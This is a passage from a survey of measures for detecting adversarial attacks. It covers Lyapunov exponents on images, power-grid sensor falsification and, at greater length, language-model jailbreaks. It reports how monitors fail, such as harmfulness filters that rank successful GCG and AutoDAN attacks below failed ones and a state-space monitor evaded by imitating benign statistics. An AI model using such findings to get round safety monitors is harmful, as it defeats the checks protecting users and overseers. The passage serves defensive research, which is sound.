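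Lyapunov stability is a different concept from the growth rate that a Lyapunov exponent measures. A system is stable in this sense if it stays near its resting state when disturbed. *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (Long, Lin and Yang, 2024) treats the making of an adversarial example as such a disturbance, and its detector separates clean from attacked images by how stable they are.

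### Reading an image as a time series

Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018), in *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, came across the pixel-series exponent by chance while looking for attacks on the motion sensors of mobile phones. They applied a standard method for time series to images:

1. Write the pixels row after row in a single line. An MNIST digit gives 784 values.
2. For each stretch of ten consecutive pixels, find at least eight similar stretches in the same image.
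3. Fit a small matrix that predicts how the differences between similar stretches change three pixels further on.
4. Combine the matrices along the line and average the growth rates, which gives four exponents.

Lyapunov exponents can be calculated without the clean original or the model, which would make them convenient for an operator. In a first test, Prabhu and colleagues trained an outlier detector on the exponents of 200 clean digits. It flagged all 100 digits that the Carlini-Wagner attack had altered, but also 16.5% of clean ones.

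The results for other attacks depended heavily on how many of the exponents the detector used. The table gives the share of attacked images the detector caught for the untargeted version of each attack.

| Attack | First two exponents | All four exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 0% | 100% |
| FGSM | 0% | 80% |
| JSMA | 3% | 4% |

JSMA, which changes as few pixels as possible, got past the detector almost every time. If the false-alarm rate was still near 16.5%, the detector flagged JSMA images less often than clean ones. Training on examples of attacks did not solve the problem. When Prabhu and colleagues trained a logistic regression on four of the five attacks and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC was at least 0.97 for every attack except JSMA, where it was 0.61.

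The exponents don't measure the size of a perturbation either. Adding the same amount to every pixel leaves the exponents unchanged, because the method uses only differences between stretches. Some of the altered images in the study differed from their originals in this way, and their exponents fell among those of the clean images.

### What the pixel-series exponents respond to

In *Approaching Adversarial Example Classification with Chaos Theory*, Pedraza, Deniz and Bueno (2020) repeated the experiment with 12 attacks and three data sets. They also processed the images in six ways, such as adding noise, to see whether the exponents still separated clean images from attacked ones.

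Detection on MNIST closely followed the number of pixels that the attack had changed. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Attack | Changed pixels, of 784 | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 784 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 658 | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 632 | 99.5% |
| Spatial (small shifts and rotations) | 334 | 80% |
| Elastic Net | 110 | 73.9% |
| Sparse | 20 | 63.1% |
| JSMA | 18 | 62.2% |

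The blank background of the digits probably explains this pattern, as it explained the principal-component signature on the same data set. A flattened digit contains long runs of zeros. An attack that changes most of the pixels, even slightly, breaks up those runs, while an attack that turns 18 pixels from black to white leaves most of the runs intact.

Histogram equalisation, a routine operation that spreads an image's brightness values more evenly, removed most of the signal for some attacks. Accuracy on Carlini-Wagner images fell from 100% to 57.71% according to the paper's text, or 54.71% according to its table, while accuracy on PGD images stayed at 100%.

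The entropy of the images helps explain the difference. Entropy here is −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. The four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) have an entropy of 1 bit. Changing them slightly to (0, 0.001, 1, 0.998) raises the entropy to 2 bits, because all four values now differ, and rounding to whole numbers brings it back to 1. On MNIST, the average entropy was 1.53 bits for clean images and 6.67 for Carlini-Wagner images. Equalisation lowered the entropy of the Carlini-Wagner images to 2.00, so it must have merged brightness values that had been distinct. PGD made much larger changes to the images, and equalisation barely lowered their entropy, from 6.28 to 6.24.

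Pedraza and colleagues describe their images as having 256 brightness levels, which would limit the entropy to 8 bits, but they report average entropies of 8.99 for one attack on MNIST and 10.00 for the same attack on CIFAR-10. Their images must have kept brightness values finer than an ordinary image file can store. Part of the signal may therefore come from these finer values, which an attacker who has to upload such a file would lose.

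Another result in the study is hard to accept. After the researchers added one type of random noise to the images, a detector using the exponents identified JSMA images on MNIST with 100% accuracy, up from 62%. Noise should not make an 18-pixel change easier to find. Adding the entropy to the detector's inputs lowered its accuracy on the same noisy images to 67%, and extra information rarely harms a working detector that much. Perhaps the clean images in the first comparison had no noise and the detector was recognising the noise instead of the attack, though the paper describes processing both sets.

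The exponents also detected attacks less accurately on more complicated pictures. According to the paper's text, mean accuracy was 91% on MNIST, 81% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 69% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain because the results in the paper's table average about 80% over the same ten attacks, or 68% without processing. On unprocessed CIFAR-10 images, accuracy was below 60% for seven of the 12 attacks, including Carlini-Wagner (58.6%) and HopSkipJump (47.8%), both of which the method detected almost perfectly on MNIST.

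Entropy alone did nearly as well as the four exponents, with mean accuracies of 88%, 74% and 62% on the three data sets, and it is far simpler to compute. Combining entropy with the exponents raised these accuracies to 93%, 86% and 74%. Entropy also shares the exponents' main weakness. On unprocessed MNIST images it identified JSMA with only 55% accuracy, because changing a few pixels barely alters the distribution of brightness values.

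Kent objects to the whole approach. An exponent compares nearby starting points, so a single image doesn't have one in the usual sense, and an adversarial image isn't necessarily a better starting point for further attacks. The pixel series compares parts of the same image instead, but the order of the pixels is not time, and reading the image column by column would produce a different series. The calculation also doesn't involve the classifier, so an image has the same exponents whether or not it fools the model. These exponents can at best serve as a signature and don't measure an attack's effect.

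### Growth between the clean and the attacked input

Kent's own measure does involve the classifier. Kent runs the clean and the attacked image through the same network and measures the gap between their hidden states (the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next) at several depths.

In one example, Kent attacked 32 food photographs with perturbations of length 0.0001. By the output of ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, the gap had grown about 747-fold. If the growth had been the same in every layer, then 747 = e^(18λ), so

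λ = ln(747)/18 ≈ 0.368 per layer.

This rate depends on how one measures length. Kent uses the root mean square, which divides the sum of squares by the number of entries before taking the root, because hidden states differ in size from layer to layer. If the photographs had 224 by 224 pixels, the same growth measured in ordinary L2 length would be only about 19-fold, and the rate would be 0.165, because the output has 101 numbers.

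The rate per layer is also a poor basis for comparing networks. Kent therefore prefers the total growth, which the paper calls the susceptibility ratio:

ψ = |h(x) − h(x + δ)| / |δ|,

where h(x) is the network's output. The ratio for a whole model, Ψ, is the geometric mean of ψ over many images and perturbation sizes. For the trained networks in the table, the rate per layer is ln(Ψ) divided by the number of layers.

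| Network | Layers | Ψ | Rate per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 781 | 0.370 |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 854 | 0.135 |
| ResNet152 | 152 | 847 | 0.044 |

A perturbation grows slightly more through ResNet152 than through ResNet18, but the growth rate per layer makes ResNet152 look about eight times less sensitive.

Growth was close to exponential only in untrained networks. In simple convolutional networks with random weights and 32 channels, Ψ rose from 0.75 with two layers to 109 with 32 layers, then fell to 96 with 64. After training, Ψ was 579 with two layers, 3,163 with 32 and 2,046 with 64. Part of the increase after training may come from the inputs, which were random noise for the untrained networks and photographs for the trained ones.

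### How well the susceptibility ratio tracks attacks

At a perturbation size of 0.01, the susceptibility ratio had a correlation of −0.911 with accuracy after attack, so the networks with higher ratios mostly got fewer attacked images right. This is among the strongest links between a candidate measure and an attack outcome. However, to compute the ratio, Kent runs an attack that takes five gradient steps to push the output as far as possible, and the accuracy comes from an attack of the same kind. The correlation therefore shows that one effect of an attack predicts another effect of much the same attack, but not that the ratio would predict the success of an unfamiliar attack.

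Much of the correlation also comes from differences between the simple networks, whose ratios varied widely. Among the ResNets, whose ratios were all between 781 and 893, Kent found only a minor link between ratio and accuracy.

On a single input, too, the ratio can be high when an attack fails and low when it succeeds. Kent describes two models under attacks of equal size. The first model's output moves from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), and the second model's from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55). The first has a ratio three times as high, but only the second changes its answer. Kent uses the example to argue that measures based on the decision boundary can be misleading, since the first model may be confident for bad reasons. But the example also shows that the ratio cannot predict wrong labels by itself, because it does not account for the distance to the boundary.

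Kent also combines the two. Suppose a model with a ratio of 25 gives five classes the scores (2.1, 0.6, 0.1, −0.5, −1.1). The nearest tie for first place is at (1.35, 1.35, 0.1, −0.5, −1.1), a root-mean-square distance of √(1.125/5) = 0.4743 away. Dividing by 25 gives an estimated safe radius of 0.019. The calculation resembles the CLEVER score, but CLEVER divides by an estimate of the largest possible growth, while Kent divides by an average. Kent warns that the result will substantially overestimate the true safe radius.

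An operator who has only the attacked image can't compute ψ for the attack that produced it, because the formula requires the clean original image. The operator could attack the received image again and compute a ratio, but that ratio would describe the new attack.

### The finite-time exponent at an input

The finite-time exponent needs only one input, since it considers every small perturbation of that input and takes the one that grows most. If σ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian from the input to layer L, the exponent is

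λ(x) = (1/L) × ln σ.

For a given network and layer, it therefore ranks inputs exactly as σ does, the sensitivity measure from the previous section.

*Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks* (Storm, Linander and colleagues, 2023) maps this quantity over the inputs of small networks. In a problem with two-dimensional inputs and two classes separated by a circle, the highest exponents formed a ridge along the decision boundary, which became sharper in deeper networks. On the ridge, total growth levelled off with depth, so the rate per layer fell, much as it does in Kent's ResNets.

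The ridge disappears as the number of neurons per layer grows, because σ approaches the same value for every input. Storm and colleagues suggest that wide networks separate the classes by spreading the inputs out in a high-dimensional space, where the last layer alone can tell them apart. The exponent then no longer shows where the boundary is, although an attacker can still cross it.

The MNIST experiment used a narrow network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons. Exponents were low or negative for typical digits and higher between the clusters. Images with high exponents were also misclassified more often, and ten networks trained from different random starts were less certain about them. A detector that flagged high exponents would therefore raise many of its false alarms on clean images that are hard to read.

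Storm and colleagues also followed an attack that gradually changed an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4. The exponent was small at the start, rose as the image approached the boundary, and fell again on the other side. A successful attack that goes well past the boundary can therefore end with a low exponent, just as it can end with a low Fisher norm. They followed only this one path and did not test the exponent as a detector.

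### When the boundary has no ridge

Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, work out when a ridge should appear. Their simplest case has two equally common classes, each a round Gaussian cloud of points. For clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 2 apart, the table gives the largest growth σ from the input to three possible outputs of a perfectly trained network. Cross-entropy and squared error are two standard ways of scoring a network's mistakes during training.

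| Distance from the boundary | Probability | Logit, trained with cross-entropy | Logit, trained with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 2 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.07 |

All three outputs have the same decision boundary. The probability and the squared-error logit flatten out away from the boundary, so their exponents peak at it. The cross-entropy logit has the same slope everywhere, so its exponent doesn't show where the boundary is. Two teams could therefore measure the same classifier trained with cross-entropy, one at the probability and the other at the logit, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the exponent marks the boundary.

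With three classes, even the probabilities can be misleading. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability a, between 1/3 and 1/2. Panahi and colleagues prove, for three evenly spaced Gaussian classes, that the exponent has a local maximum on the boundary if a is above about 0.379 and a local minimum if it is below. Close to the point where all three classes meet, a is near 1/3, so an input on the boundary has a lower exponent than inputs just to either side.

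Hidden layers add another complication because they can contain information that the final layer ignores. In one of the paper's examples, the network computes two hidden numbers but bases its answer only on the first. Growth in the first number is 1 on the boundary and 0.42 at a distance of 1, but growth measured across both numbers is 1.01 on the boundary and 2.04 at a distance of 1. An exponent measured in that hidden layer would therefore be higher away from the boundary than on it.

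The exponents can also differ widely between classifiers with nearly the same accuracy. Panahi and colleagues trained a small network, copied it, and trained both copies further. The first copy continued with ordinary cross-entropy training, while the second was also rewarded for concentrating its hidden-layer growth near the boundary. In the first copy, 19.2% of 4,813 test points had more growth than the nearest point on the boundary, compared with 0.12% in the second. Panahi and colleagues did not attack either copy, so the experiment doesn't show whether concentrating growth near the boundary makes a network harder to fool.

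### Training networks to have lower exponents

If large exponents make a model vulnerable, then reducing them should make it more robust. Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) tried this on neural differential equations in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. In these models, the hidden state changes continuously from time 0 to time T, following a learned equation, instead of layer by layer. The finite-time exponent is then (1/T) × ln σ.

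They trained two such models, both with T = 10, to separate two interlocking half-moons of points. The ridges of high exponents lay close to the decision boundaries but didn't match them exactly, because the exponent excludes the final layer, which turns the end state into a prediction. They then added a training penalty for exponents above 0.05.

Applying the penalty over the whole time span achieved little. In one model the exponents fell almost everywhere, but the predictions barely changed because the final layer learned to compensate. For example, halving the end states and doubling the final layer's weights would lower the exponent by ln(2)/10 = 0.069 but leave every prediction the same, so the model would be no harder to attack.

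Penalizing only the early part of the flow worked better. It widened the band around the boundary where the model was unsure, and the model still separated the two classes. Kuehn and Wöhrer see this as an improvement in robustness, since a model that is unsure near the boundary makes fewer confident mistakes there. But they report no attack success rates, and a wider band of uncertainty doesn't by itself move the boundary further from the data. They leave larger problems, such as image classification, to future work.

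### Attacks on systems that evolve in time

Dynamical measures fit a power grid more naturally than an image because a grid changes over time. Sensors across the grid report voltages to a control centre, typically 20 to 60 times a second. An attacker can falsify some of these readings and make the controllers respond to a disturbance that doesn't exist. *Model-Agnostic Algorithm for Real-Time Attack Identification in Power Grid using Koopman Modes* (Nandanoori, Kundu and colleagues, 2020) aims to find the falsified sensors without a physical model of the grid.

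Their method rests on Koopman theory, which describes a nonlinear system by a linear rule. The rule acts on functions of the system's state and may need infinitely many of them, so in practice the method fits a finite matrix that turns one set of sensor readings into the next. The readings then split into modes, which are patterns across the sensors that each change at a fixed rate:

yₖ ≈ μ₁ᵏv₁ + μ₂ᵏv₂ + …,

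where yₖ is the list of readings at step k, each vector v gives a mode's size at every sensor, and each number μ gives its growth and oscillation per step. A mode with μ = 1.1 grows by 10% per step. Its growth rate is ln(1.1) ≈ 0.095, the counterpart of a Lyapunov exponent. The method has four steps:

1. Fit the matrix to a stretch of recent readings.
2. Use it to predict the next, shorter stretch, and subtract the prediction from what the sensors reported.
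3. Split these errors into modes and record how strongly each sensor takes part in each mode.
4. Rescale the results so that every mode and every sensor counts equally, then sort the sensors into groups with similar patterns.

The last step assumes that a natural event, such as a sudden rise in demand, disturbs neighbouring parts of the grid in similar ways, while a falsified signal leaves an unusual pattern at the attacked sensors. Nandanoori and colleagues tested the method on a simulated grid with 68 nodes. Demand changed at one node after 38 seconds. One second later, an attacker began to falsify the readings at four other nodes, using a false signal that grew in proportion to the disturbance to mask the attack. The method correctly identified all four nodes within another second.

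That is one simulated attack, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate. The grouping step may also split the sensors without an attack. The first step presumably needs readings from before the attack, since otherwise the matrix would encode the falsified signal as normal behaviour.

The method identifies where the attack is but doesn't estimate the damage, because the rescaling removes the information an estimate would need. It discards the growth rates by giving every mode equal weight, and the size of the errors by giving every sensor equal weight. If one sensor's errors are 100 times as large as another's, in the same proportions across the modes, the two sensors end up with identical patterns.

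An operator could roughly estimate the size of the false signal from the second step, by taking the difference between the reported and predicted readings. This has the same weakness as subtracting a reconstructed clean image, because the difference also contains every error in the prediction, including the effect of the change in demand. Even knowing the exact size of the false signal would not be enough to determine the harm, which depends on how the controllers react. In the simulation, the effect on the grid's frequency was delayed, and the sudden change in the readings when the attack stopped triggered a further response. Predicting these effects would require a model of the grid and its controllers, which the method was designed to work without.

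## Internal-state measures for attacks on language models

A language model processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pixel norms have no direct counterpart for prompts because the number that identifies a token is only a label. Token 500 is no closer in meaning to token 501 than to token 20,000. Counting the positions where tokens differ doesn't work well either. Rewording "Please open the door" as "Please do open the door" changes four of the five positions, although the request stays the same.

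The model converts each token into an embedding, and embeddings have distances between them. A researcher can shift an embedding by any small amount, but someone typing a prompt can only use the embeddings of real tokens. Several researchers have therefore looked for signs of an attack in the model's hidden states instead.

### Growth in jumps

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, measured how small disturbances grow in a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering. They perturbed the prompt's embeddings because they could not control the size of a change in text. The perturbations were random rather than adversarial, with lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005. The model always picked the most likely next token, so any difference between two runs came from the perturbation.

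Within a single pass through the layers, the disturbance grew regularly, and in the middle layers its size was almost exactly proportional to its initial size. Across the generated text, it grew in jumps. Both runs typically began with the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then the disturbance changed one token, and the two texts quickly diverged. About 10% of the pairs followed other patterns.

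Such jumps mean that a single Lyapunov exponent can't be reliably estimated for the whole text, because the exponent describes steady exponential growth. Suppose the distance between two runs stays at 0.001 for 40 tokens, jumps to 0.3 at the 41st, and stays there. The growth rate is 0 over the first 40 tokens, ln(300)/41 = 0.139 over the first 41, and 0.071 over the first 80. Jaca and colleagues found that exponential curves generally fitted their data poorly, so they also report the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the outputs of two runs first differ. An operator could measure this for any prompt by running the model on slightly perturbed copies, but it would describe the model's sensitivity to random changes, not what an attacker had achieved.

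### Strength and success of a jailbreak

Either of two scores from Angell and colleagues can be the outcome that an internal measure should predict. A jailbreak prompt's strength is the mean of the judge's scores over the sampled responses, and its success is the maximum of those scores.

Suppose a judge scores five responses to one prompt 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3 and 1. The prompt's strength is the mean score, 0.3, and its success is the highest score, 1. If another prompt gets 0.4 five times, its strength and success are both 0.4. The second prompt is stronger, but only the first has a response that reaches 0.5, the threshold Angell and colleagues use for a successful jailbreak on a target model. A measure could therefore rank prompts well by strength but badly by success. The judge's errors also affect both numbers.

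A prompt's strength on one model also helps to predict its success on similar models. Angell and colleagues measured the similarity of two models by finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 ordinary prompts in each model's hidden states, then calculating how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. No pair of highly similar models showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Measuring strength requires generating and judging responses, but most of the internal measures below can be computed before the model writes anything.

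### Changes of direction between layers

Rahman (2025), in *The Laminar Flow Hypothesis*, follows the hidden state of the prompt's last token from layer to layer. The "semantic velocity" at layer l is

vₗ = 1 − (hₗ · hₗ₊₁) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖hₗ₊₁‖),

where hₗ is the hidden state. It is 0 if the state keeps its direction and 1 if it turns by a right angle. "Semantic turbulence" is the variance of the velocity over the middle 80% of the layers.

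Turbulence measures how unevenly a state turns across layers, not how much it turns. If a state moves from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) and then to (0, 1), its velocities are 0.2 and 0.4, and its turbulence, the variance of those velocities, is 0.01. A state that turned by a right angle at every layer would have a velocity of 1 throughout and a turbulence of 0.

Rahman compared ten benign prompts with ten adversarial ones on two small models. Average turbulence was 75.4% higher for the adversarial prompts on Qwen2-1.5B but 22.0% lower on Gemma-2B. A detector that flagged high turbulence would therefore tend to flag the benign prompts on Gemma-2B. Rahman suggests that safety training creates an internal conflict in Qwen2 and a reflex-like refusal in Gemma, but reports no responses from either model that could confirm this. The benign prompts were everyday questions and tasks, so subject matter could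 also explain part of the difference.

The experiment tests only whether adversarial and benign prompts differ on average. It gives no AUROC and doesn't compare successful attacks with failed ones.

### Entropy along the prompt

*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) measures how a model's uncertainty changes from token to token within a prompt. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This gives each possible next token v a probability p(v). The entropy of these probabilities at position t, Hₜ = −Σ p(v) × log p(v), is low when a few tokens have most of the probability.

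They then measure the trend of the entropy values with monotonicity and Kendall's τ. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in the direction typical of harmful prompts for that model. Kendall's τ compares every pair of positions, subtracts the number of falling pairs from the number of rising pairs, and divides by the total number of pairs. For the entropies 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, three of the four steps go down, so the monotonicity is 0.75 if the typical direction is down. Nine of the ten pairs fall and one rises, so τ is −0.8.

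The table gives AUROCs for separating harmful from benign prompts at a layer about 69% of the way through each model. The typical direction was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma. The ordinary benign prompts came from two general collections. The look-alikes were harmless prompts written in a style similar to harmful ones.

| Model | Monotonicity, ordinary prompts | Kendall's τ, ordinary prompts | Monotonicity, look-alikes | Kendall's τ, look-alikes |
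|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.798 | 0.348 | 0.351 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.752 | 0.347 | 0.417 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.759 | 0.796 | 0.436 | 0.320 |

Every average fell below 0.5 against the look-alikes, so the harmless prompts usually looked more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They have not yet compared the signal with simple baselines such as prompt length or wording, which might separate the ordinary prompts just as well.

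The harmful prompts, which the paper calls jailbreaks, come from collections of harmful requests, and nobody checked whether the models complied with them. The results are therefore about recognising harmful requests, and the paper explicitly leaves detecting successful jailbreaks out of scope.

### The spectral radius of a state-space model

State-space models such as Mamba compress everything they have processed into a fixed-size state, which they update at every token:

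hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ,

where xₜ is the new input. The matrix Āₜ determines how much of the old state survives. Its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In Mamba, where Āₜ is diagonal, a constant radius of 0.98 means that at most 13% of the initial state remains after 100 tokens. With a radius of 0.32, at most 0.3% remains after five.

*SpectralGuard* (Bonetto, 2026) studies attacks that lower this radius so that the model forgets earlier parts of the text. The attacker's goal is to damage the model's reasoning, not to obtain forbidden output as in a jailbreak. In one experiment on a Mamba model with 130 million parameters, the attack lowered the average radius from 0.98 to 0.32 and accuracy from 72.3% to 19.8%.

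Bonetto tested two versions of a monitor for such attacks on 250 attacked and 250 benign prompts. The simpler version used the average radius in the first layer. It flagged 67% of the benign prompts and had an F1 score of 0.619, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by flagging every prompt. The second version used the radius and related statistics from all 24 layers. It caught 245 of the attacked prompts and flagged 15 benign ones, for an F1 score of 0.961. Its score fell to 0.842 when the attacker knew about this version and imitated benign statistics.

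These results measure detection, since the benchmark labels prompts as attacked or benign and not by how much the model forgot. The evidence about effect comes from a separate set of 500 memory tests, in which the radius correlated with accuracy at 0.49. Accuracy was above 80% when the radius was at least 0.95 and below 30% when it was under 0.85.

Bonetto also capped the radius directly to show that a low radius causes forgetting. But capping it at 0.99 in a single layer cut accuracy from 100% to 2%, even though the radius had averaged 0.98 on ordinary prompts in the attack experiment. A cap above the usual value should change little, so the intervention may have disrupted the model in another way. None of these experiments ranks attacks by success.

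### A shift towards the jailbroken state

Adding an image to a harmful request can make a vision-language model less likely to refuse. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, measure the part of the image's influence that is related to jailbreaking:

1. Average the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused, and separately of those it answered.
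2. Take the direction from the first average to the second and scale it to length 1. Call this d.
3. For a new input, subtract the hidden state for the text alone from the hidden state for the text and image together. Call the difference Δh.
4. Compute the jailbreak-related shift, s = Δh · d.

Suppose the average refused state is (1, 0) and the average jailbroken state is (4, 4), so the unit vector from the first to the second is d = (0.6, 0.8). An image that moves the state by (2, 1) has a shift of 2.0 along d, while one that moves it by (4, −3) has a shift of 0, even though it moves the state more than twice as far. The calculation doesn't need the image's clean original, because an operator can run the text alone and use that state as the baseline.

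In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models tested, the shift divided by the length of Δh tended to be above 0.3 for jailbroken inputs and below 0.1 for benign ones. The average shift also rose with the attack success rate when the researchers grouped inputs by the amount of harmful content in the image, or by how closely the image matched the text. Group averages don't show how well the shift ranks individual inputs. The researchers tested individual inputs by their position along d (h · d), which separated jailbroken inputs from refused ones with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers.

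They also changed the hidden states directly and found that the direction d influences the outcome as well as being correlated with it. Pushing the states of refused requests along d turned 67.7% to 80.1% of them into jailbreaks. Removing the shift at inference lowered the jailbreak success rate on LLaVA from 84.9% to 12.4% for one set of harmful requests.

Of the four internal measures described so far, researchers tested only this one on whether attacks succeed. Finding d requires examples of successful attacks and of refusals, although 50 of each were enough. The measure applies only to attacks that include an image, and the largest model in the main tests had 19 billion parameters.

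### Harmfulness scores that rank successful attacks too low

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that a score that separates harmful from benign prompts can still give the most dangerous attacks lower values than less dangerous ones.

The main score uses attention weights, which determine how much one position in the text draws on another. The method inserts three learned vectors at a fixed place before the user's text and records how much attention the last position gives them. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts converts these values into a score from 0 to 1. The fixed place matters because many other scores use positions that move when an attack changes the prompt.

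The researchers took 100 benign and 100 harmful requests and paired each with an attacked version. They generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, leaving out the inserted vectors, and used the language model Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

| | Plain requests | Attacked requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful response | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC, harmful against benign requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
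| AUROC, successful against failed harmful requests | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The attack made harmful responses more common while making harmful requests look less harmful. Based on the average effects that the paper reports, it lowered the scores of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised those of benign requests by about 0.03. The attack succeeded on 27 harmful requests and failed on 73. Across the 1,971 possible pairs of one success and one failure, the successful request had the higher score in only about 22%, which is an AUROC of about 0.22 (95% interval 0.109 to 0.343).

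Comparing each attacked request with its plain version shows which successes the attack caused. Llama gave no harmful response to 95 of the plain harmful requests, and 23 of these succeeded after the attack. Those 23 tended to score lower than the other 72, with an AUROC of 0.254. The change in score caused by the attack was less informative, with an AUROC of 0.421. Successes also tended to score lower than failures among the plain requests, so the attack did not create this reversal, although only five plain requests succeeded.

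A filter based on the score therefore mostly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold that flagged about 5% of benign prompts, it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks but only 14.8% of the successful ones. The share of successful attacks among those it let through rose from 27% to 35%. The filter still reduced the number of successful attacks from 27 to 23. The four it stopped are about 2.6 times as many as random blocking would stop with the same false-alarm rate.

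### Seven attack families

Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven published attack methods on the same Llama model. The success rates below are based on Llama Guard 3's verdicts. The last two columns give the AUROC for distinguishing successful from failed attacks, as classified by each of two judges. An asterisk marks a 95% interval entirely below 0.5.

| Attack | Requests | Success rate, plain | Success rate, attacked | AUROC, Llama Guard 3 | AUROC, Qwen3 |
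|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 200 | 10% | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 200 | 10% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GCG | 100 | 11% | 17% | 0.19* | 0.26* |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 5% | 34% | 0.20* | 0.24* |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 50 | 2% | 38% | 0.28* | 0.51 |
| PAIR | 100 | 5% | 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| TAP | 50 | 2% | 16% | 0.31 | 0.21* |

Six of the 14 results are clearly below chance, and none is clearly above it. Only GCG and AutoDAN are clearly below chance under both judges, while Best-of-N, Many-shot and PAIR are not clearly below it under either. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the score fails to predict success than that it always ranks attacks backwards.

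Results on other models are similar. The researchers computed the score from Llama, Mistral and Qwen and compared each version with the responses of all three models. Six of the nine combinations were clearly below chance, and again none was clearly above. The combinations that used Mistral's responses provide little evidence about attacks, because Mistral complied with 68% of the plain harmful requests and 70% of the attacked ones.

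Pooling the 23 results gives an AUROC of 0.313 (interval 0.212 to 0.422). All 23 use the same pool of 200 harmful requests, and the researchers estimate that they are equivalent to only about 2.5 independent results.

### Why the ranking might reverse

Luo and colleagues suggest that an attack weakens the internal features that signal harmfulness and separately changes the processes that determine whether the model complies. They present this as a hypothesis, but they rejected several simpler explanations. The inserted vectors can't be the cause of the reversal, because a version of the score without them still had an AUROC of 0.149. Longer prompts spread the model's attention more thinly, but correcting for this did not remove the reversal. Prompt length explained only about 4% of the variation in the score.

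The reversal also appears among plain requests, which suggests that the requests themselves contribute to it. A mildly harmful request may get a low harmfulness score and also be more likely to get an answer, with or without an attack. This can't be the whole explanation, since a lower score still went with more success after the researchers controlled for the plain request's score and the attack family. Differences between kinds of attack also contribute. In the main experiment, comparing requests relative to the average for their kind of attack weakened the reversal, raising the figure from 0.220 to 0.333.

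### Whether the vision-language result contradicts this

Wei and colleagues' positive result for vision-language models concerns a different quantity from the score in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*. They found their direction by comparing harmful requests that jailbroke the model with harmful requests it refused, while the score comes from comparing harmful with benign prompts. Both findings can hold in the same model, as an example with three hidden states shows.

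| Hidden state | Harmfulness score (first number) | Position along the jailbreak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful and refused, (4, 0) | 4 | −1.26 |
| Harmful and jailbroken, (3, 3) | 3 | 1.90 |

The first number separates benign from harmful requests perfectly but is lower for the jailbroken request than for the refused one. The jailbreak direction correctly places the jailbroken request above the refused one, but it places the refused request below the benign one, so it is a poor measure of harmfulness. Wei and colleagues report a similar arrangement in LLaVA, where the direction of greatest variation separated benign from harmful inputs and the direction of second-greatest variation separated refused from jailbroken ones.

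Luo and colleagues tested this more directly by training a new classifier on the same internal features, with attack success instead of harmfulness as the label. It separated successful from failed attacks with an AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the harmfulness score. The features therefore contained information about success, but the first classifier had been trained to predict harmfulness.

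The two papers emphasise different mechanisms. Wei and colleagues argue that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse, and point out that many jailbroken responses contain safety warnings. Luo and colleagues suggest that attacks weaken the signs of harm. Both explanations can be partly true, since harmful requests in the Llama experiment remained fairly easy to separate from benign ones after the attack. The papers would contradict each other only if a harmful-against-benign score ranked successful image attacks above failed ones, and Wei and colleagues do not report testing this.

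Training on success works less well when the attack is unfamiliar. The new classifier's AUROC was 0.875 on a kind of attack left out of its training data. When the researchers trained and tested the method on a more varied set of 350 prompts from another collection, the AUROC fell to 0.725, compared with 0.651 for a classifier that used only the words. They also cite earlier work on Llama-3.1-8B in which classifiers trained on the success of some attack families did worse than chance on others.

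## Testing a candidate measure against attack outcomes

A score can recognise harmful prompts well and still rank successful jailbreaks below failed ones. To avoid confusing the two abilities, Luo and colleagues separate three claims about a score. Construct validity means the score ranks inputs by the property its builders meant it to measure, such as harmfulness. Outcome validity means it ranks attacks by whether they succeed, on a named model and according to a named judge. Decision validity means a threshold chosen on one set of inputs keeps about the same error rates on another. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the next, so a test has to start from the claim someone wants to rely on.

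### The claim, the outcome and the unit

The claim should name one meaning of strength, because each meaning calls for a different comparison.

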